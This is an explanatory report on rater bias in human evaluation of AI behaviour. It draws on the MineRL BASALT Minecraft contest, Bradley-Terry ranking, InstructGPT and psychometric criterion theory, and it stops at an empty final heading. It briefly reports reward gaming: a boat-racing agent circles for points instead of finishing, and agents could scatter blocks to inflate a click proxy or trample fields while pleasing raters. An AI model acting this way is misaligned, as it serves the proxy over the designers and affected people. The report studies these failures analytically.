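# Rater bias in human evaluation of AI behaviour: what raters judge and what designers value

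## How people judge AI behaviour, and the question one competition raised

In human evaluation, people judge how well an AI system performed. Developers use it when no formula can mark the result right or wrong, as with a summary of an article or a chatbot's advice. The people who judge are called raters, and they may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. In this report, the designer is whoever sets the task, whether a developer, a contest organiser or a client. Rater bias is a consistent tendency among raters to give weight to features that should not count, or to overlook features that should.

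The 2021 MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competition is a useful example of such judging because its organisers published the tasks, the procedure and their own worries about it. Entrants had to produce agents, programs that act on their own, to play Minecraft, a video game in which players roam a world of blocks, dig, build and keep animals.

### Tasks without a formula

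Many game-playing programs learn from a reward function, a formula that turns events in the game into points. The program tries things and does more of whatever earned points. This works well when the designer can write down what counts as success. When the organisers ran BASALT again in 2022, they added a warm-up task whose success is easy to define, crafting a diamond shovel. The agent earned points for each stage on the way and 2,048 for the shovel.

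Designers can often write only a formula that approximates success. For example, an agent learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that it could keep raising its score by circling forever to collect bonus items, and it never finished the race. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such failures happen because the designer writes the formula as a rough indication of what they want, but training treats it as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation, including ones the designer never thought of.

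The four BASALT tasks had no reward function. Instead, AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, published a short English description of each task.

In the cave task the agent starts on a plain and has to explore until it finds a natural cave. In the waterfall task it starts in the mountains with two buckets of water. The instructions in AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* are to build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it throws a snowball counts as the picture.

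The other two tasks took place in a village. In AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen*, the agent had to fence off a pen beside one of the houses and get two animals of the same kind into it without harming the village. Harm included taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. In AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse*, the hardest task, the agent had to build a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place such as next to the path, again without harming the village. It then had to give a brief tour by turning slowly to show all the walls and the roof.

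A program could check parts of this. The game tracks every block and animal, so counting the cows inside a fence is fairly easy. It is harder to write a program that judges what is "beautiful", "appropriate" or "in the style of the village", or what counts as "harm". A person who had read the examples of harm would also object to an agent that bricked up a villager's front door, even though the list doesn't include that case.

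Rough proxy measures exist, but training an agent to maximise them is risky. In *BEDD*, a collection of recordings and judgements from the 2022 edition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) used right mouse clicks as a proxy for blocks placed. Human players made around 180 such clicks when building a house, so an agent that makes none has almost certainly built nothing. However, an agent rewarded for each click could score highly by scattering blocks around the village. Milani and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring such numbers during training but warn against using them as the target.

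Shah and colleagues saw human judges as an "unavoidable evil" for tasks like these, since any other measure would probably need a formal definition of success, which nobody has.

### From videos to picks

Each entrant submitted a separate trained agent for every task. The organisers then ran the agents in test worlds. Minecraft generates a world from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same world, so the organisers could start different agents in the same spot and record a video of what each one did.

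Raters judged agents by pairwise comparison, deciding which of two behaviours was better. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a single "match", in which the organisers choose two agents, one task and one seed, and show a rater a video of each agent. The rater decides which agent completed the task better. Using the same seed matters because if one agent started beside a cave and the other far from one, the rater would partly be judging luck.

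Raters worked from the same task description as the entrants. The organisers also planned to calibrate raters by first showing them example runs with an indication of how good each one was. In the first round, website visitors and the entrants themselves supplied the comparisons. The best agents advanced to a second round, where the judges were paid contractors with no entry in the contest. This was meant to keep out sabotage and careless clicking. A reasonably stable ranking required thousands of comparisons.

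Milani and colleagues say raters compared agents instead of giving each a mark out of ten because the tasks were difficult. It is hard to decide what mark a half-finished waterfall deserves, and harder to mark consistently from one agent to the next. Choosing between two half-finished attempts is easier. In 2022, one rater gave a usable preference in the waterfall task even though neither player had done what it required. The rater explained that the left player could not get up the mountainside, while the right one had at least moved around competently.

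Raters could choose a draw when they had no preference. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of answers were draws in 2021, and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The reason for the drop is unclear, because the agents had improved and the organisers had also switched from a small pool of contractors to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

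On the 2022 form for the house task, raters first judged whether each player had harmed the village. They then compared the players on who chose the better location, whose structure looked most like a house, who left fewer stray blocks, who used the right materials, who matched the village style, whose house looked better, and who seemed more human. Finally, they picked the better player overall and justified their choice in at least 100 characters. The ranking was based on these overall picks. The form had no rule for how much damage to the village should count against a better-looking house, so each rater decided individually.

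### From picks to scores

Counting wins would be the obvious way to turn picks into a ranking, but an agent that happened to meet weak opponents would come out too high. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each system one number, its score, and ties the scores to the chance of winning a comparison. If sA is the score of system A and sB the score of system B, then

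P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

Here exp is the exponential function. When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the chance is one half. As A's lead grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the chance approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Nobody knows the scores beforehand, so a computer estimates them from the record of who beat whom. It searches for the scores that would have made that record most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation. A win over a strong opponent then raises a score more than a win over a weak one.

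People usually publish the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points is a quarter of that, so the odds are ten to the power of one quarter, about 1.78 to 1, and the leading system should win 1.78/2.78 of its comparisons, or about 64%. (In the units of the formula, the same lead is 0.576.) This advantage is smaller than the number may suggest, since the trailing system should still win more than one comparison in three.

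The scores also predict results for pairs that were never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win about 76% of the time. These predictions assume that one number per system is enough to capture raters' preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B for its style, B to C for its tidiness, and C to A because C did not disturb the village. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences, and the model will give all three systems nearly equal scores.

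The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 500 points to every system's score changes nothing, and a score has meaning only within the group of systems compared. The scores are calculated entirely from the raters' picks, so a fact about the house or the village can affect them only through how raters judged it.

BASALT used TrueSkill, a related method that also tracks how uncertain each agent's score is. The organisers used that uncertainty to choose the matches where another judgement would be most informative. To combine the four tasks, they took an agent's score on each task, subtracted the average over all entrants and divided by the spread of the scores, so that no one task would dominate. They then averaged the four results. They never divided by less than 1, because on a task where all agents behaved much alike, dividing by a tiny spread would have exaggerated trivial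 differences.

Much the same procedure now ranks chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a public website that collects pairwise preferences from visitors. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the names only after the vote. The Bradley-Terry model has since become a common way to rank language models, according to *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which ran its own arena for Basque. Unlike in BASALT, visitors supply the task as well as the verdict, so there is no common written description to check the votes against.

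### The same picks as a training signal

The comparisons described so far test finished agents, and raters' picks decide where each agent ranks. Developers can also use those picks, as information about what people want, to change an agent.

Learning from human feedback means training a system on signals from people instead of a hand-written goal. Shah and colleagues use "feedback" broadly, for any information about what the designer intends. One kind is demonstrations, and the organisers gave entrants recordings of people doing each task, along with a simple agent trained to copy them. The agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because people spend nearly all of each recording climbing and looking about, and only a moment pouring the water. Another kind is corrections, in which a person watches the agent and points to the moment when it should have emptied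 the bucket.

Comparisons are a third kind, and they need an extra step because an agent in training may produce far more behaviour than people could watch. The developer shows raters a modest number of pairs of short clips and records which clip they prefer in each pair. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences by scoring clips so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Once trained, the reward model can score any amount of new behaviour without a person present, and the agent trains on these scores as it would on points in a game. As the agent's behaviour changes, the developer can collect comparisons on new clips and update the reward model.

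The mathematics is already familiar. For entrants who wanted to try out their methods without paying real raters, Shah and colleagues gave a formula for simulating comparisons between two stretches of behaviour, 1 and 2, with rewards R1 and R2:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βR1)/(exp(βR1) + exp(βR2))

β sets how consistently the simulated rater picks the better clip. At zero the picks are random, and at high values the rater rarely errs. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(βR1) gives the Bradley-Terry formula again, with βR in place of the score. A ranking gives each agent a score, while a reward model estimates one for each clip from its contents.

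KAIROS, a team in the 2022 contest, used human preferences to help train a Minecraft agent. Milani and colleagues report that people compared pairs of videos of the agent at work, and the team fitted a reward model to their preferences using the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent then trained on the learned reward together with human demonstrations.

When designers cannot write a formula for what they want, they can use raters' choices to award a prize or train an agent. Raters may weigh the wrong things, but Shah and colleagues, who acknowledged this possibility, did not consider it a major problem for a contest. It still raises the question of whether a system should aim to be chosen by raters or to do what the designer wants.

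## Rater judgement, designer intent and real-world value: how they differ

An agent can win raters' approval, do what its designer wanted, or both, without benefiting anyone. Rater judgement is the verdict raters give, individually or pooled into a score. Designer intent is what the designer wants the system to do, including anything the written task leaves out, such as not bricking up people's front doors. Real-world value is the good or harm the behaviour does to the people it affects, however anyone judged it at the time.

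Little of real-world value is at stake in a Minecraft contest, since only computer characters live in the villages. But Shah and colleagues hope that agents will eventually help people with large projects on public multiplayer servers, where a village would belong to other players. If an agent tore up those players' farm to build a handsome house, they would be worse off, even if raters loved the video and the designer had never thought about farms.

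Rater judgement, designer intent and real-world value usually agree. An agent that walks into a lake and stays there fails by all three. But any two of them can differ, and the distinction matters when they do.

### Cases where the targets part

Shah and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace, without realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. They expect that a human assistant would point this out and ask for confirmation, or perhaps refuse. A rater comparing an assistant that buys the necklace at once with one that asks about the rent first will probably prefer the one that asks. Alice is the designer here because she set the task, and she wanted the necklace. The rater's preference goes against her request but leaves her better off.

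It is clearer to limit designer intent to what the designer actually wants when setting the task. By this definition, asking was not what Alice intended, even though she also wants to keep her home. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, the intentions behind those instructions, the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, and the person's interests. King Midas got the golden touch he asked for, but his instructions did not match what he meant. Alice means exactly what she says, but her intention rests on a mistake, and only her informed preference would be different. If informed preferences counted as intent, no designer could ever intend a mistake.

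Raters can also be wrong. Suppose a man who is having a heart attack asks a chatbot whether his chest pain is heartburn. One answer reassures him and another urges him to call an ambulance. He gives the reassuring answer a thumbs up. The developer wanted sound advice, so the ambulance answer serves both the developer's intent and the man's health, but his rating favours the other one.

This man lacked information, one of the reasons Gabriel gives for people preferring things that harm them. Others are addiction, caring far more about today than about next year, and a wish to hurt oneself. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may come to expect little. A rater who has never had good medical care might give high marks to mediocre medical advice. Some preferences are malicious. A user may be delighted with a cruel message about a colleague, who has no say in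 the rating.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that people's choices are not enough to guide AI systems. It gives the example of clicking on a link, which may not benefit the person or reflect their values.

Sometimes the designer's aim is bad for users. A company may want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. If the company tells raters to prefer whichever reply is more likely to keep the conversation going, and they do so carefully, rater judgement will match designer intent almost perfectly. Users may still spend more time on the chatbot than is good for them. High agreement between raters and designers is therefore weak evidence of value unless we have a separate reason to think the designer wants something good.

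Layout is harder to judge because its value depends on the task and the reader. When ratings rise with headings and numbered steps, raters may be responding to appearance or to real usefulness. Numbered steps may determine whether a frightened parent uses an adrenaline injector correctly on a child, but they add almost nothing to a reply that names the capital of Peru. No list of "superficial" features will therefore be right for all tasks and all readers.

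### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) is an unusually frank account of whose wishes a trained system ends up following. It describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on demonstrations and comparisons from people. In a section on whom they were aligning the model to, Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have aligned it to "human values".

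About 40 contractors had the most direct influence, by writing demonstrations and choosing between outputs. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them partly for how well they spotted sensitive requests and how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task. Even so, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Because of the cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, so the data could seldom show where others would have chosen differently.

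The researchers also put their own preferences into the model by writing the contractors' instructions and answering their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied the requests, and the contractors could not see what a customer planned to do with a reply. The customers were unrepresentative, since most came from a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer might want to maximise the time end users spend on a platform when the end users do not want this.

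So there were at least two designers, the researchers and the customer, who may have wanted different things. The contractors provided the rater judgement. The real-world value depended on end users and other people the replies might affect, most of whom had no direct say. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the method could fit a model to a particular group for a particular use. They did not claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

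Ouyang and colleagues' results include a small example of raters' judgements differing from designers' intent. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. InstructGPT then sometimes hedged on simple questions, offering several possible answers when one was fairly clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that contractors had tended to reward hedging and that the reward model had learned this. They did not test the explanation, but it is plausible because raters can easily see hedging but can only tell whether it is warranted if they know the answer.

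### Overweighted and missed features

Raters can give a feature too much or too little weight. A feature is overweighted if it affects the rating more than it affects the value, and missed if it matters to the value but affects the rating too little or not at all. An overweighted feature may still deserve some weight.

Raters often make both errors in the same verdict. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that human preference ratings under-represent factuality and that crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertively phrased text. In that case, raters overweight the confident tone and miss the inaccuracy, and the tone may be why they miss it.

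A correlation between a feature and ratings is not enough to show that raters overweight the feature. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated 29,347 chatbot responses. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based proxies for the surveyed qualities.

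A longer answer may contain more of what the raters wanted to know, so this result does not necessarily show poor judgement. People who gave a quality priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, even though they did not favour answers with more of the corresponding text measure. The mismatch may therefore come partly from the text measures. PRISM does not measure how much length contributes to the value of an answer, so it cannot show that raters gave length too much weight.

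Psychologists faced the same two errors when they tested job applicants. To find out whether a hiring test works, they compare its results with a criterion, a standard such as a supervisor's later rating of each employee. But the supervisor may be a poor judge. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validating tests but made little effort to study how to construct the criterion. AI developers are now in a similar position because human ratings have become their criterion. They increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and they check those judges by how often they agree with human ratings, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

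*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes four biases adapted from Brogden and Taylor. Criterion deficiency means leaving out something pertinent, as when raters miss a feature entirely. Criterion contamination means including something extraneous, which is the extreme case of overweighting because the feature deserves no weight at all. Criterion distortion means weighting elements improperly when combining them, and it is the closest term for giving the wrong amount of weight to features that deserve some. Scale units can also be unequal, as when a rater makes the step from 8 to 9 much harder than the step from 4 to 5. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem because raters don't give scores.

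Contamination also has a narrower meaning. A supervisor may rate an employee's work more highly because they know the employee did very well on the hiring test, which makes the test seem to predict the quality of the work. A chatbot's brand could influence voters in the same way, so arenas have good reason to hide the models' names until after the vote.

The standard terms in educational testing come from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as knowledge of mathematics. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and omits important parts of the attribute, as when raters miss a relevant feature. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something else, as when raters reward a feature that has no bearing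 on the attribute. Messick thought both threats operate in every assessment.

Irrelevant influences can make a score too high or too low. A history test with needlessly difficult wording gives poor readers scores that are too low, a problem Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when, for example, a clue in the format gives away the answer and some people score too high. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) identifies copying the AI's answer as a powerful new source of easiness in tests of how well people use AI. In human ratings of AI, one preference can produce both effects. If raters like polish, a polished wrong answer scores too high and a correct answer in plain text scores too low.

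Messick discussed another form of the layout problem. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant if a test is meant to measure mathematical knowledge, but it is relevant if the test is meant to measure the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard. So the designer has to decide what the ratings are supposed to measure before anyone can say which features distort them. Messick therefore treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. For example, an arena score could be a valid measure of which chatbots visitors enjoy but a poor measure of which ones give safe medical advice.

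### Bias, noise and disagreement

Raters may agree completely and still be biased, because they can share the same bias. They may also disagree without being biased, because individual judgements are noisy. A rater who is tired or glances away from the video at the wrong moment may pick one agent, but would pick the other on another day. This noise averages out over many judgements. Shah and colleagues listed bias and variance as separate problems and planned to overcome the variance by playing enough matches.

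Two raters may watch the same videos attentively and, without either making a mistake, disagree about whether a trampled wheat field matters more than an ugly roof. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how many hold each view, but it cannot settle which view should count. Ouyang and colleagues observe that the average preference may not be the right target. For example, if a text mostly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give that group's judgement more weight.

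Guerdan and colleagues show how a rating form can mix these sources of variation. They begin with the set of answers that a rater would consistently find reasonable after careful thought. Inattention may change that set. The rater then has to choose a single answer on the form, even if two seem reasonable. The published percentages reflect the rater's considered views, any inattention and the forced choice.

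The last step can matter a lot. For example, 100 people might have to mark a comment as harmful or harmless. Thirty think only "harmful" is right, thirty think only "harmless" is right, and forty find both defensible. If the forty split evenly, 50% of the answers will be "harmful". If they all choose "harmful" to be safe, the figure will be 70%, even though no one's opinion of the comment has changed and no one has made a mistake.

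Careless and dishonest raters are a further problem. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, distinguish apathetic voters, who click at random, from adversarial voters, who try to push a particular model up the ranking. They call votes "arbitrary" when sincere people choose by personal taste between answers to an open-ended question, and they insist that these votes are not noise. If many people cannot agree on which answer is better, their disagreement is useful information about how close the two models are.

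Random clicking mainly shrinks the measured differences between systems. If a system should win 64% of its comparisons and a tenth of the votes are random, it will win 0.9 × 64% + 5%, or about 63%. With enough votes, the order of the systems stays the same. Adversarial votes bias the results because they all push in one direction, and collecting more votes from the same people makes the bias worse.

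Zhao and colleagues found that disagreeing with other raters may not be a reliable sign of carelessness on open questions. They recruited four computer science students with a keen interest in the field and gave them unlimited time to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated each answer on its thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style, and could ask for clarification. Their agreement was at best about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, and on some dimensions it was below chance. Four students are a small sample, but these were about as conscientious as raters get. On questions like these, a filter for disagreement would have removed careful votes as well as careless ones.

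### The lens model

Psychologists have a formula for measuring how much noise and bias each contribute to a judge's errors. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model. Brunswik observed that people usually cannot see what they are trying to judge and have to infer it through a "lens" of cues. For example, a doctor estimating how long a patient will live has to rely on what is on a microscope slide.

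Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond took up the model to study clinical judgement, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. In 1964 Hammond's group and the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published the statistics for it. The researcher collects many cases and fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the truth, and the other predicts what the judge will say. Each is a weighted sum of the cues plus an error, which is whatever the cues leave unexplained. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting equation:

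ra = G Re Rs + C √(1 − Re²) √(1 − Rs²)

For ratings of AI behaviour, the truth is the real-world value and the judge is the rater. The symbols then mean the following.

- ra, achievement, is the correlation between the ratings and the value.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 when the rater gives the cues the same relative weights as they have in the value, and it falls when the rater overweights some cues and misses others.
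- Re, predictability, is the correlation between the value and its best prediction from the cues. It is below 1 when the value depends on something that the cues do not reveal.
- Rs, consistency, is the correlation between the ratings and their best prediction from the cues. A rater who applies the same weights every time has an Rs of 1.
- C is the correlation between the two errors. It is above zero when the rater responds to something valuable that the researcher left off the list of cues, or combines the cues in some useful way that a weighted sum cannot capture.

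When C is zero, achievement is G × Re × Rs, so a low value for any of the three limits achievement. Rs can understate a rater's consistency. A rater who rejects every house whose builder harmed the village, however beautiful the house, is applying a firm rule that a weighted sum describes badly, so the formula will count part of that firmness as inconsistency.

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens model results from 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C only 0.05. Matching was worse when there were more cues, at 0.71 with more than three cues against 0.88 with fewer. It may therefore be worse for a task like the village house, which has many features.

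Some results are much worse than the averages. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgements had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived.

Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated how accurate judgements would be if a formula with the judge's own weights replaced the judge. The formula's average correlation with the truth was 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges themselves. It contained no knowledge that the judges lacked, but it applied their weights the same way every time. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes from this line of research that inconsistency typically limits human judgement more than bias does.

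That may well be true of a single judge. But an AI ranking usually pools thousands of judgements, which removes much of the inconsistency, so bias makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

### The village house in numbers

An invented version of the village house task shows how this works. Suppose an agent's result has only three features:

- x1, how well the house fits the village style
- x2, how far the village is unharmed
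- x3, how attractive the closing tour is

All three are standardised, meaning that the average agent scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. They are also uncorrelated, so knowing one says nothing about the others. For the people who will live with the result, let

value = 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2

The tour is worth nothing to them once it is over. The raters are watching a video, in which the tour is prominent and a trampled field is easy to overlook. Let

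rating = 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x3

The raters weigh style correctly, overweight the tour and miss the village altogether.

Suppose two agents' houses fit the style equally well, with x1 at 0. The careful agent has x2 = 1 and x3 = −1, so its value is 0.8 and its rating is −0.8. The showy agent has x2 = −1 and x3 = 1, so its value is −0.8 and its rating is 0.8. The raters will always prefer the showy agent, even though the careful agent has the higher value.

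Because the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the covariance of value and rating over all agents is the sum of the products of matching weights: 0.6 × 0.6 for style, 0.8 × 0 for the village and 0 × 0.8 for the tour. The total is 0.36. Each formula has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the correlation is also 0.36. In the lens model, G is 0.36, and Re and Rs are both 1.

Now suppose the organisers can correct one error. If they persuade raters to ignore the tour, the rating becomes 0.6 x1. The covariance is still 0.36, but the rating's standard deviation falls to 0.6, so the correlation is 0.36/0.6, or 0.60. If they instead persuade raters to give the village a weight of 0.8, while the tour still affects the rating, the covariance rises to 0.36 + 0.64, or 1. The rating's variance rises to 1.64 and its standard deviation to about 1.28, so the correlation is 1/1.28, or 0.78.

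The table also gives the share of pairwise comparisons in which the rater would pick the more valuable result, assuming the features follow a bell curve.

| Raters | Correlation with value | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight the tour, miss the village | 0.36 | 62% |
| Ignore the tour, miss the village | 0.60 | 70% |
| Overweight the tour, notice the village | 0.78 | 79% |
| Ignore the tour, notice the village | 1.00 | 100% |

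With these weights, adding the missed feature helps more than removing the overweighted one. Different weights could reverse this, but the example is still a reason not to spend all one's effort removing suspicious features such as length or polish, since the larger loss may come from something raters never looked at.

Raters might overlook the damage to the village because they don't care about it or because the video never shows it. The lens model gives these two cases different values of G and Re. If the damage is visible and raters ignore it, G is 0.36 and Re is 1, as above. If the damage happens off camera, the visible cues predict value only through style, so Re is 0.6, and G, now calculated from style and tour alone, is also 0.6. The product of G and Re is 0.36 in both cases, so the ratings are equally bad, but clearer instructions can help only in the first case. The second needs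 a camera angle that shows the damage.

So far the raters have been perfectly consistent. If each one instead adds random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.75, Rs falls to 0.8. With C at 0, the correlation between one rater's judgements and the value is then 0.36 × 1 × 0.8, or about 0.29. Averaging over four raters raises it to 0.34, and over ten raters to 0.35. Even endless raters would only bring it back to the original 0.36, because averaging removes random scatter but not the bias that all the raters share from looking at the tour instead of the village.

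This is the difference between reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely separate ratings of the same behaviour agree, and validity is how well the ratings reflect what people take them to measure. If two separate panels of ten raters judged the same houses, their average ratings would correlate at about 0.95, which most researchers would consider excellent, but each panel's correlation with value would still be 0.35. As *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* observes, people often assume that reliable ratings are valid, and reliability is much easier to measure.

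Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this problem with a larger set of artificial data. The paper simulates 7,200 ratings by language models of 120 written requests, with a built-in bias towards length. Repeated ratings agreed almost perfectly, and the pooled ratings passed the usual tests of agreement with simulated human raters. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested for length directly. A preference that all raters share looks like a real difference between the things they are rating, so it can make the ratings seem more reliable.

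Biases that raters do not share are easier to reduce. Suppose half of the people judging the village houses make the errors described above and the other half weigh everything correctly. Their pooled rating is 0.6 x1 + 0.4 x2 + 0.4 x3, and its correlation with value is 0.82. Recruiting a different kind of rater can therefore reduce bias that would remain if more raters of the same kind were recruited.

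The assumption that the features are uncorrelated also matters. In practice, an agent that can build in the right style is probably also better at avoiding the crops and giving a tour. If each pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, the original raters' scores would have a correlation of 0.78 with value, even though these raters ignore the village completely. The correlation would be higher only because agents that are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and the raters would be judging no better than before. This tendency can disappear once an agent trains on the ratings and learns to improve its tour alone.

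## The argument for scoring a competition on rater judgement

In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, the plan for the first BASALT contest, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) discuss rater bias in one short paragraph. They accept that raters may overlook things the organisers care about, or give a lot of weight to things that hardly matter. They don't think this does much damage, because "participants should be optimizing for how the raters will judge their agents", not for what the organisers prefer. They add that in real applications someone would also have to make sure that rater judgement correlates with real-world value, but a contest doesn't need this.

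The paragraph leaves much of the reasoning unstated. Read together with the rest of the proposal, it seems to go like this:

1. The contest compares methods for teaching agents a goal that is hard to specify.
2. Any goal will serve for this comparison, provided that people can convey it and can judge whether an agent has achieved it.
3. Entrants can find out how the raters judge.
4. A method that is better at learning goals will therefore tend to win, whether or not the organisers share the raters' taste.

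Shah and colleagues never say outright that any goal will serve, but most of the argument rests on it.

### Why any goal might do

Before BASALT, researchers usually tested these methods on games and simulated robots with a built-in score. They trained the agent with human feedback and then measured its score. But in such environments, an agent can often score well without learning the goal from feedback. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity still tend to score well. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, also earns points for staying upright. A learning algorithm given a constant reward still reached 1,000 points in Hopper, about a third of an expert's score.

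Minecraft has fewer built-in hints about what a player should do. A player who starts in a village can build a house, rob the farms or walk away, and nothing in the game makes any of these the goal. If an agent builds a house in the local style, the idea must have come from people. It therefore matters little whether a house was the best thing to ask for, just as someone testing how well drivers follow spoken directions can choose almost any destination.

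In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, gave another reason for relying on raters. The organisers wanted tasks that no program could score, because anyone could turn a scoring program into a reward function and train on it. That left human evaluation as the "ground truth". Shah also expected people to avoid the Hopper mistake, since anyone can see when a robot is standing still.

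If rater judgement is the ground truth, raters can be inconsistent about who won but cannot be wrong. The invented village house example shows when this assumption is harmless. Raters gave style a weight of 0.6 and the tour 0.8, but missed damage to the village. A strong learner, trained on feedback from people with the same taste, reaches 1 on both features and scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A weak learner reaches 0.5 on both and scores 0.7.

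Suppose a different panel ignores the tour and gives the 0.8 to an unharmed village. Both entrants retrain on feedback from people who share this panel's taste and again score 1.4 and 0.7, so the same method wins even though the agents behave differently.

A third entrant might not use learning at all. Its programmer has scripted a spectacular tour, which scores 2 on that feature, and the agent is average at everything else.

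| Entry | Panel that rewards style and the tour | Panel that rewards style and an unharmed village |
|---|---|---|
| Strong learner | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Weak learner | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Scripted tour | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The script comes first with one panel and last with the other, so the choice of panel can decide the contest if an entrant has an easier way to produce a feature the raters reward. The choice makes no difference if all entrants learn what the raters want and are equally good at learning either goal.

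The example also explains the restriction about real applications. A bias that all entrants can learn may cancel out of the ranking, but it remains in the agents' behaviour. The strong learner deserves to beat the weak one with either panel, but the agent it trains for the first panel has not learned to spare the village. The organisers can delete that agent after awarding the prize, but if a company sold it, the agent would trample customers' fields.

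### The hope of building what designers intend

In the proposal's abstract, Shah and colleagues hope the contest will help people build AI systems that do what their designers intend, even when nobody can formalise that intent. This aim fits poorly with a ranking that doesn't take the designers' wishes into account.

They also hoped to make AI easier to regulate. Legislators cannot define "fair" or "safe" precisely enough for a program to check. They could instead require companies to train systems to match what a reasonable person would call fair, and the systems would learn that concept from human feedback. Such a law would achieve little if the people giving feedback mostly responded to whatever looked good in a short video.

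The organisers could reply that the contest tests methods for learning from human feedback, and that later users can apply those methods to better goals. A method that learns Minecraft players' idea of a beautiful waterfall might also learn a hospital's idea of a good discharge letter, if the hospital supplies the feedback. The hospital would have to find people who know what a good letter contains. This reply fits the proposal's rules, which let entrants use any kind of feedback that a contractor who knew Minecraft could give after less than half an hour of extra instruction. Their methods therefore had to work with people who had no special insight into what the organisers wanted.

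This reply is mostly convincing, but it assumes that a method good at learning one goal will be good at learning another. That is plausible when people can see and judge both goals equally well. But designers often want things that no rater can see, such as an undamaged field behind the camera. A method trained on people's comparisons of clips will learn little about that field, while one that copies careful human players may pick up some of their care even though nobody mentions it. A contest scored on videos could therefore rank the comparison method higher when copying would serve the designer better.

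Shah and colleagues acknowledge, in a footnote about recommender systems, that learning from human feedback can only match a particular person's view of what improves a user's well-being. Competition organisers avoid this problem by announcing whose judgement counts.

### Winning with a script

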